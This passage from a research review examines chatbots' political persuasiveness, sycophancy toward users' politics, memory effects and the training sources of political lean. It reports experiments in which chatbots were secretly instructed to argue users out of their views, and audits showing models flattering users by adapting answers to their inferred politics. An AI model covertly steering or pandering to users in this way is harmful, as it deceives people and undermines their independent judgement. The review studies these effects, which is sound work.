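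How far people move also depends on the chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the second, chatbots argued against each participant's view on either a $15 minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people taking its side by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. If these differences carry over to ordinary use, Grok shifts its users' opinions less than the other three chatbots do when the gap between the chatbot's view and the user's is the same.

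All four models also moved people further towards the Democratic position than towards the Republican one (16.9 points against 7.9 for Grok). This could mean that a left-leaning chatbot steers people more than an equally right-leaning one. But the participants who heard the Democratic arguments had opposed the policy, and they may have been easier to persuade than its supporters. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from only two issues.

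Chen, Kalla and Le found no overall benefit from telling models to concentrate on information. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0 points. These results cast some doubt on the role of facts in persuasion, though Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested that role more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more.

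The researchers then made the models write replies of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending them, as the debaters did. Checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction also made the replies shorter and slower, so it doesn't isolate the effect of facts, but it suggests that much of a chatbot's advantage comes from how much material it can produce.

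The same study followed people for longer than earlier studies had. Five to ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These chatbots were all told to persuade. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) instead tested GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made its answers liberal or conservative. This is closer to a default chatbot with a very strong lean. In the study, 299 Democrats and Republicans divided a city's budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget.

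In another task, participants used the model to learn about obscure policies. About 80 per cent began by asking what the policy was, and only about 6 per cent asked for the model's opinion. The slanted answers still shifted many participants' views, whether or not they noticed the slant.

Even the neutral version moved people of both parties to the left on two topics, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act, a law against trafficking in illegally taken wildlife. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so people could have shifted simply because they learned that such a law exists. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, conversations with default models produced no detectable shift. The results probably differ because the instructions made the slant appear in nearly every answer, while default models rarely expressed their measured lean in conversation.

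### Eight weeks of covert argument

Experiments like these pay people to discuss a subject the researchers choose. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service to see what happens when users choose the subject. They emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For four weeks, participants got used to the service by doing paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option.

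The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, in one or two sentences, and at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 used an unmodified chatbot. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

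Velez and colleagues picked basic income because they thought opinions on it would be easy to influence. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits into conversations about jobs, taxes or automation. But after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economic news story and a set of suggested questions about money to everyone's home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had seen a mention.

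Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0 to 0.069. The researchers also randomly assigned 632 people from the unmodified group to a single conversation at the end of the study, in which a chatbot openly challenged their view. About four in five took part, and the conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 SD. On support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument moved about 1 per cent of people to the chatbot's side, which could be chance, while the open conversation moved 21 per cent.

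Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. For people who heard the argument because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as people whose topics gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Some people still noticed them, and the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

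A smaller test during the first four weeks may be more relevant to default chatbots. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or weighed its pros and cons. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 SD relative to the balanced one, and the difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later. When people discussed the subject, a slanted answer moved them about half as much as open persuasion did in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because social media is a different topic from basic income.

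The comparison group also used a chatbot, so the eight-week result measures only the added effect of the secret instruction. It doesn't show that a chatbot's default lean is harmless.

It is still relevant to moderation, because the chatbot argued against basic income to its supporters and for it to its opponents, so whenever it persuaded someone, opinions moved closer together. If a participant starts one SD above the average and the chatbot argues for a position one SD below it, the 80/20 rule would move the participant a fifth of that distance, or 0.4 SD. This is close to the effect of the open conversation, but about twelve times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. Nobody measured the chatbot's position on this scale, so the comparison is approximate, but the rule seems to fit people who have just argued with a chatbot much better than people who have used one for two months.

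### How many people talk to chatbots about politics

Surveys disagree widely about how many people use chatbots for political information. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots. About four in ten adults use them to search for information, but only 13 per cent say they use them to get news. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which suggests that up to 44 per cent do so at least occasionally. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of US voters surveyed in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues found that 13 per cent of eligible British voters, or about a third of chatbot users, had used chatbots to look for political information in the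 week before the 2024 election.

Much of the disagreement arises because the surveys asked different questions. Verasight's figure includes people who ask a political question only a few times a year. In its earlier survey, *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025), about 24 per cent of adults did so at least once a week. Pew asked about news, and someone who asks ChatGPT how tariffs work may not think of that as news. The British figure covers a single week when fewer people used chatbots. The Pew and Verasight results are still hard to reconcile. If half of adults use chatbots and 44 per cent of adults use them for politics, then nearly nine in ten users must use them for politics. Perhaps Verasight's respondents use chatbots more than the average American.

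Politics looks rarer in records of actual conversations. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million conversations from public collections and found political content in 3.9 per cent, using a definition broad enough to include asking for help with a complaint to a government agency. The conversations came from people who agreed to release them or shared them publicly, who may not be typical users. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. The voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) are therefore unusual, though 0.01 per cent of a billion conversations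 would still be 100,000.

Many people can have political conversations with chatbots even if only a small share of all conversations are political. If 5.75 per cent of conversations are political and someone has ten conversations a week, the chance that at least one is political is about 45 per cent. But some people discuss politics constantly and others never do, so the actual share of users is smaller than that.

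In many political conversations, the chatbot also has little room to influence the user. Zu found that users mostly want information, drafts or help with documents, and seldom express an opinion. Someone who asks for a letter to a senator opposing a bill has already chosen a side. The chatbot has much more room to influence someone who asks it to explain the bill, because its explanation can mention some effects and leave out others.

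### What this adds up to

A rough estimate of how far chatbots move average opinion on one policy is

average shift = share of people who discuss it × shift per conversation × consistency of direction.

Consistency is the share of conversations that push towards the chatbot's lean minus the share that push the other way. It is 1 if every conversation pushes the same way and 0 if equal numbers push each way.

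Immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations on the service that Velez and colleagues built. At ten conversations a week, about 21 per cent of users would discuss it at least once in eight weeks if the topic were spread evenly among them. Since about half of adults use chatbots, that is roughly 10 per cent of adults. This estimate is probably too high, because the study paid people to chat and interest in immigration is not spread evenly.

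The highest reasonable value for the shift per conversation is the 9.4 points from the *Science* study. A slanted answer might shift opinion by about 5 points, if the 0.168 SD effect from the social media test is applied to a scale with an SD of 30 points. In the LessWrong test, which put the Post's questions to GPT-5.5 without a system prompt, 34 per cent of answers gave only left-leaning arguments. If the other answers had no direction, consistency would be 0.34. Consistency was about zero in the default conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues studied, because only half of them ended on the side of the model's measured position.

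| Assumption | Share of adults who discuss the policy | Shift per conversation, in points out of 100 | Consistency | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every conversation is open persuasion in one direction | 10% | 9.4 | 1 | 0.94 |
| A third of answers are slanted | 10% | 5 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| The lean doesn't show in conversation | 10% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The 80/20 rule, with the chatbot at 40 and the public at 50 | 100% | 2 | 1 | 2 |

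The 80/20 rule gives an average shift about twice as large as constant open persuasion would and twelve times as large as occasional slanted answers would, mainly because under the rule everyone has a conversation on every topic.

The rule predicts that the parties' opinions converge, but how much they do also depends on how many people discuss policy with a chatbot. If everyone discussed a policy with one and followed the rule exactly, the gap between the parties' averages would shrink by 20 per cent. If only 10 per cent of each party did, it would shrink by 2 per cent. If their opinions then drifted back as they did in the *Science* study, the reduction would be less than 1 per cent after a month.

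These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because a five-point move on one study's scale is not the same as a five-point move on another's. The *Science* study measured British people's agreement with single statements, the social media test used an index of five questions, and Burn-Murdoch placed people on a left-right scale built from American survey items.

The true effect could be larger if people come across AI-written political answers without looking for them. Caucus AI expects far more voters to see election information in Google's AI summaries than to ask a chatbot for it. The effect could also build up over years of use. Weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no sign of growth, but the arguments were brief and concerned one policy. A default lean could affect answers on dozens of subjects.

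Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Velez and colleagues write that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

Consistency is the least certain number in the calculation. If a chatbot gave liberals left-leaning answers and conservatives right-leaning ones, consistency would be close to zero, and average opinion would barely move even if the two groups grew further apart in their views.

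## Whether chatbots adapt their politics to the user

A chatbot that argues for gun control with liberals and for gun rights with conservatives reflects users' opinions instead of changing them, at least under the 80/20 rule.

Real people's opinions might change as they talk to a chatbot. Someone who mildly supports a ban on assault rifles may end up supporting it strongly after hearing three new arguments for it. Lazovich raised this worry about an early ChatGPT model in *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, comparing the risk to the "filter bubbles" that researchers have linked to personalised feeds, where people mostly see what confirms their views. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which talking to AI made attitudes on contested issues more extreme. In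 *DeliberationBench*, opinions became slightly more spread out, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as the cause.

### How a chatbot picks up a user's politics

Some users say that they are Republicans or Democrats, while others reveal it through the wording of a question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests three such cues: contested terms, loaded premises and facts about the user's life. For example, "illegal aliens" would count as a contested term, and "Why did the border policy fail?" as a question with a loaded premise.

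Stored memory is the least visible way a chatbot could adapt its answers to a user. ChatGPT condenses earlier conversations into notes that can affect later answers. In a study of 2,050 such notes from eighty users, described in the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT had created 96 per cent without an explicit request. Even with memory turned off, models often still have access to the user's full name and approximate location, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project.

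### When users state who they are

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put 573 questions to 12 models almost every day from late July to mid-November 2024. They asked each question in 22 forms, some beginning with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". All the models changed their answers to some extent. Gemini models changed most, followed by Claude and then GPT models. The changes were largest for questions about the candidates, events and the significance of the election.

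Cen and colleagues measured how much the meaning of an answer changed, but not whether it moved towards the user's party. Some of the change may also have been noise, because Gemini 1.0 Pro gave different answers to the same question on different days, even with the randomness set to zero and no web access. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that Cen advises developers to start with a fairly generic answer and add detail as the conversation goes on.

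*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) measured which way chatbots' answers shift when users state their politics. It tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 Pew survey questions on which the two parties' supporters differed most. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, depending on the model. When the prompt instead described the user as a "progressive Democrat", it rose to between 85 and 93 per cent.

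A model could take the prompt as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift.

They also argue that the left lean in such tests comes partly from models guessing who is testing them. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time, even if the prompt gave no clue about the person. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. But most of the lean seems to remain for users who give no hint of their politics. In a smaller follow-up test, the models' answers to a retiree who got the survey in the mail moved right by only about 7 per cent as much as their answers to a conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly to please academics, they should have leaned much less for the retiree.

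Fu and colleagues asked 13 models to comment on short news items, with or without a description of the user's political type, and with or without a first-person opinion from the user. All 13 moved towards the politics they associated with the description, even when the user expressed no opinion. On a 20-point scale, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave answers 15.8 points apart to right-wing and left-wing types, but it moved slightly away from stated opinions. Llama 3.3 70B adapted more to opinions than to types, with gaps of 10.3 and 4.6 points. A test that varies only the description or only the opinion can therefore miss a model that adapts strongly to the other.

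When users gave both a description of themselves and an opinion, the effect was usually close to the larger of the two separate effects and well below their sum. Adaptation to a description was also harder to notice than adaptation to an opinion. Model judges found that 20 per cent of answers left out one side's facts when the user gave only a description, compared with 28 per cent when the user stated an opinion and 9 per cent when the user gave neither. These shifts are probably larger than most users would see, because the models were instructed to give an opinion, which default chatbots often avoid.

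### Whole conversations with 2026 models

Few people state their party before asking a question. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scripted 7,500 conversations that were closer to ordinary use. The user chatted about a topic for seven messages and revealed a view on it. The user then asked a question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored the abortion answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal.

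| Model | Answers that took a position | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average for any group of users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

The groups of users ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Google's Gemma 4 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strong conservatives and 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else, but it didn't consistently agree with those conservatives.

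GPT-5.5 answered often enough to allow a rough estimate of b, which measures how far a chatbot follows its user. Assuming the five groups' own views are evenly spaced from 0 to 10, its answer moved by about 0.3 points for each point of difference between users. It gave strong conservatives a position near the middle and strong liberals one somewhat milder than their own. Under the 80/20 rule, this would reduce the standard deviation of opinions by about 14 per cent instead of 20.

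DeepSeek and Grok were different. When they took a position with a strong conservative, they nearly always said that abortion should be illegal in all cases, which would not moderate the user's views. They refused to answer the direct question most of the time, but the conversation before it was not necessarily neutral. By the user's fourth statement of opinion, before any direct question, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

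How far a model follows its user also depends on the subject. All six models followed the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they can adapt to users even though they showed restraint on abortion. On climate change, four of them gave sceptics nearly the same answers as people who accept the science. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it took their side outright.

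A new version of a chatbot can also change which users it follows. In February 2026, Grok 3 followed both liberal and conservative users on abortion, but by July, Grok 4.3 followed only conservatives. If refusals count as 5, the average answer moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a test that gives each chatbot a single position would have missed most of the change.

*AI Pandering* found that chatbots moved towards the user's view in most conversations, but it put them under much heavier pressure. Its simulated users had instructions to win the chatbot over, and they stopped only when they judged that they had succeeded or never would.

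### What memory changes

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment that collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 students and GPT-4.1 Mini, with an average of 90 queries per student. Several models then answered new questions with and without this history. The personal advice questions described situations in which Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Adding a short profile of the student, like the notes that chatbots store, raised the share of replies with no criticism by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after long conversations that had nothing to do with the student.

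The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how closely the model's explanations of policies on ten topics matched their own views. Giving the model their chat history made no significant difference on average. The match improved only if the model could infer the student's politics. It was a quarter to half a point better when the model described those politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing. Two weeks of chats about subjects like homework and recipes may therefore make a chatbot more flattering without bringing its political answers closer to the user's views.

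Each student saw only one explanation with the history and one without, and rated the two differently about half the time. Because a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, some of those differences would have appeared with no history at all.

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University designed its audit to deal with this. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. The participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension sent questions through each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

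Two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans). The four answers to each question appeared together in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

Suppose the two answers with memory score 1 and 2, and the two without it score −1 and 0. The average gap between an answer with memory and one without is 2 points. Two answers in the same setting also differ by 1 point, which can only be random variation, so memory accounts for the remaining 1 point. Someone who asked only once in each setting would have attributed the whole gap to memory. Asking twice matters most for measuring how much answers change, because a gap is never negative and random variation always adds to it. It matters less for measuring direction, since random movements to the left and right tend to cancel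 out over many people.

Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, more than random variation would explain (p < 0.001). On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party, though this result is less certain (p < 0.05). The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

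A small average change can hide large changes for individual users. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off, but with memory on, the chatbot recommended the Democratic candidate in an answer that scored −3. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for included such a recommendation. Both came with memory on, but there would be a one-in-four chance of that even if memory made no difference.

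The Algorithms+Elections Project calls these results preliminary and says the numbers may change as it refines its methods and data. The results also come from one chatbot in the last days of a campaign, when its developer had particular reason to be careful. The users studied were people willing to install a researcher's browser extension.

### Whether adaptation cancels the lean

A chatbot can have a political leaning and still adapt to its user's politics. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) found that six models leaned towards left-wing and green positions, but moved strongly towards a politician's party when the prompt presented the user as that politician.

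Adapting to the user's politics doesn't necessarily reduce a chatbot's average lean. On abortion, GPT-5.5's answers to strong liberals and strong conservatives averaged 6.61, close to the 6.79 it gave when it had no information about the user, because it moved left for the liberals about as far as it moved right for the conservatives. Its answers to the conservatives were still well to the left of their own views, but less so than if it had answered everyone alike.

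Adaptation reduces a chatbot's average lean if it is one-sided. If a chatbot that answers −0.4 to everyone starts answering 0.2 to the conservative half of its users, its average answer moves from −0.4 to −0.1. Törnberg and Schimmel's results look like this, since by their main measure the models moved eight times as far for Republicans as for Democrats. But the models had little room to move further left on those questions, and in Timoneda's conversations most models followed liberals more readily than conservatives before the direct question. One-sided adaptation is therefore an unreliable way to balance a chatbot's lean.

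Memory alone seems too weak to cancel a sizable lean. If ChatGPT's answer to a question were 0.5 points on the Democratic side, a shift as small as Princeton's would still leave a typical Republican with an answer about 0.4 points on that side.

This fits Burn-Murdoch's statement, quoted by Hvylya, that chatbots directed hardliners "away from extreme beliefs on average" even when they had information about the hardliners' politics. But the Princeton audit measured only the effect of memory. Each participant used the same wording in both settings, so the comparison couldn't show any effect of wording, and nobody argued with the chatbot. Burn-Murdoch's simulated partisans presumably expressed their views as they talked, which gives a chatbot much more to adapt to.

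Timoneda's conversations, the closer comparison, support Burn-Murdoch only in part. GPT-5.5 behaved as he describes. On abortion, DeepSeek and Grok did so only if their many refusals are counted as moderate positions, which could easily happen in an average over 61 topics. A strong conservative who got a direct answer from Grok would usually have heard their own view repeated.

These audits scored chatbots' answers but didn't measure whether users' opinions changed, so they can't show whether people hold a view more strongly after a chatbot repeats it back to them. Researchers could test this by randomly turning memory on or off for people who discuss politics with a chatbot, then asking how strongly they hold their views.

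## How training and sources give chatbots a political lean

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly committed to political neutrality, yet most chatbots lean left on policy questions even when given no information about the user. This lean can arise without anyone choosing it, from the text a model is trained on, the ratings later used to shape its answers, or the pages it retrieves when it searches the web.

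### The political content of training text

Companies rarely publish the text used to train their chatbots, so researchers study open models whose developers release it. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues took random samples of the training text for three such models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose collections don't overlap. They used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

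| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | Main training of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later training of OLMo 3 on filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Training of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Training of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
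| Pairs of better and worse answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

More than nine in ten documents are neutral, mostly because they have nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles the classifier identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets instead of the content of each document, also showed a left lean in three of the collections.

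Most of the main training text comes from broad scrapes of the web, so Wikipedia, which MediaCat credits with chatbots' moderate tone, is unlikely to be the main cause of their political lean. Filtering doesn't change much, since Dolmino 3, a higher-quality selection, has almost the same political balance as Dolma 3. Ceron and colleagues don't explain why web text leans left. Perhaps journalists, academics and other graduates write more of it.

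The researchers also compared the documents' positions in eight policy areas, such as welfare and migration, with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting quizzes. The average correlation was 0.88, so the models' answers mostly matched the positions in their training text. But each correlation comes from only eight points, and some of the positions, such as more environmental protection, are widely popular. A model's answers could match its training text on those without any partisan skew. Researchers would have to change the text and retrain the model to show that the text causes the lean.

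A model trained on a left-leaning mixture of text can produce both left-leaning and right-leaning statements, rather than consistently expressing mildly left-leaning opinions. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 84 unfinished sentences to complete. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but in another completion it described abortion access as a right. Given the name of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, it wrote in the foundation's voice. A base model that reproduced the proportions in Dolma 3 would give about 36 right-leaning continuations for every 64 left-leaning ones.

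### Before and after post-training

The post-trained version of Llama instead called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments on each side, and it did much the same for every other political opening. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) reports a similar change in three families of open models. The share of neutral answers rose from 3 to 22 per cent in Gemma, from 0 to 11 per cent in Llama and from 5 to 16 per cent in Qwen.

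Tam argues that the same models still come out on the left in political tests because those tests usually make them agree or disagree, which rules out the balanced answer they would otherwise give. With randomness set to the minimum, even a slight tendency to agree with a left-wing statement produces a left-wing answer every time.

This explains part of the lean, but probably not all of it. In the LessWrong test without a system prompt, GPT-5.5's answers were unrestricted, and a third of them still contained only left-leaning arguments. Americans of both parties also saw a left slant in free-text answers from most companies' models.

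Tam also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in Llama's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that separates Republican from Democratic language. Tam then pushed the activations towards a component associated with progressive advocacy. The base model began attacking the federal ban on funding for abortion, while the post-trained model kept listing perspectives. Post-training seems to have disconnected the partisan material from the model's answers without removing it. In earlier work, however, pushing the post-trained model along the whole partisan direction did make its text more partisan.

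If larger models work the same way, this could help explain why a chatbot that is neutral with most people can become partisan with a user who reveals strong views, as Grok and DeepSeek did on abortion in Timoneda's conversations. Tam suggested this explanation but didn't test it, and Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024.

Early research suggested that post-training created the left lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that Santurkar and colleagues found base models tended to be further right and moved left with further training. But Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 already supported the same side as the finished model in each policy area, though less consistently, and that post-training mostly made its positions stronger. Base models follow instructions badly, so their answers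 to survey questions are hard to interpret, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, it no longer seems right to say that post-training creates the lean in general.

The examples used in OLMo 3's post-training could well have strengthened the model's political lean. They contain less political material than the web text, but that material is more one-sided, with about six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

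### How a reward model can tilt the answers

Post-training often uses a reward model, a second language model that scores possible answers. To build one, a developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and records which they prefer. Training adjusts the scores until the preferred answers tend to come out higher. In the usual formula, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

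e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a gap of one point gives 73 per cent.

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores without straying too far from what it wrote before. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this training:

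new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score).

The larger β is, the more the scores count.

Suppose a user asks whether to raise the minimum wage, and the model is equally likely to write two replies. One supports an increase and cites official statistics on low pay. The other opposes it on the principle that employers and workers should be free to agree on a wage. Raters like references, so the first reply scores half a point more. Its probability rises from 50 to 62 per cent if β is 1, or to 88 per cent if β is 4. The chatbot then supports a higher minimum wage more often because raters rewarded careful sourcing. The lean would have gone the other way if the second reply had cited studies of job losses and the first had appealed to fairness.

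A preference for inoffensive answers can also produce a political lean. If raters mark down anything that disparages a group, an argument for stricter immigration limits that dwells on crimes by migrants will lose more points than an argument that migrants pay taxes. The chatbot may then learn to avoid mentioning crime, even when a user asks for the best case on both sides.

This mechanism is plausible, since *EVALUESTEER* (2025) found that reward models consistently weight style over values when the two conflict. But it can't be the whole explanation. Fulay and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences still gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

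The researchers then trained reward models on true and false statements instead of human preferences. They used models of three sizes and four sets of statements, about science, everyday knowledge, common misconceptions and entries in Wikipedia, after removing the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and statement set, the model scored left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left.

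One possible reason is that true statements in the training sets happened to be worded more like left-leaning ones. To check this, Fulay and colleagues trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean only for the set of everyday facts, not for the other three sets.

Both kinds of reward model favoured the left on climate, energy and labour unions, and the right on taxes. On climate, part of the disagreement between the parties is about facts, so training on true statements might reasonably favour one side. That explains the lean on labour unions much less well. GPT-3.5 may also have written better statements for the left.

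The base model is another likely source of the lean. Fulay and colleagues trained their reward models to recognise true statements, starting from Pythia. Pythia was trained on The Pile, a collection of text in which Ceron and colleagues later counted 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. If true statements and left-leaning ones appear in similar contexts in that text, a reward model trained only to recognise true statements could also score left-leaning ones higher.

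Christian and colleagues have since shown that reward models inherit values from their base models. They compared ten reward models built from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, using prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The base models already differed in this way, and the difference persisted when the researchers trained new reward models from both on identical data. The study did not measure political lean, but it makes inheritance a good explanation for what Fulay and colleagues found.

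Elle's results fit less well. Seven open reward models, scored on Pew survey questions, came closest to the opinions of people in the American South with less formal education, which is not what one would expect if the models all leaned left. One of the seven, UltraRM, had leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' test. The difference may come from Elle's method, which turned each model's scores into a spread of answers. A wide spread will best match groups whose members disagree with each other, whatever their politics.

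*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) presents the lean as unavoidable, but it also cites work in which models took right-leaning positions on some topics. "Inevitable" is too strong, since taxes are a counterexample even among reward models.

### What chatbots read when they search

A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up a political lean from the pages it finds. The best-known case comes from Japan's snap election of February 2026. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 prompts to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Two of the five were versions of the same Grok model with different search tools. Each prompt described a voter's sex and region, usually added an opinion on one issue, and asked which of eleven parties to vote for.

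When the voter gave no opinion, the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party at most 7 per cent of the time, and three of the five recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41 to 50 per cent of their answers. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, a left-wing position, recommendations for the Communists rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, although two other parties, the Social Democrats and Reiwa, hold the same position. These chatbots directed people with a single left-wing opinion to a party near the far left of the ballot rather than towards the centre.

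Miyazaki and Hall blame the information available to the models. The Communist Party puts its newspaper, *Akahata*, online for free, and the party's website was among the sources the models cited most. Party sites were the main source in 42 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's answers. When asked to sort web addresses into journalism and public relations, models often put *Akahata* under journalism. Meanwhile, the Japanese newspaper publishers' association says major papers have put up technical barriers to the programs AI companies use to collect web pages. Hall's article on the study, *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (Free Systems), recommends licensing deals to give chatbots access to independent reporting.

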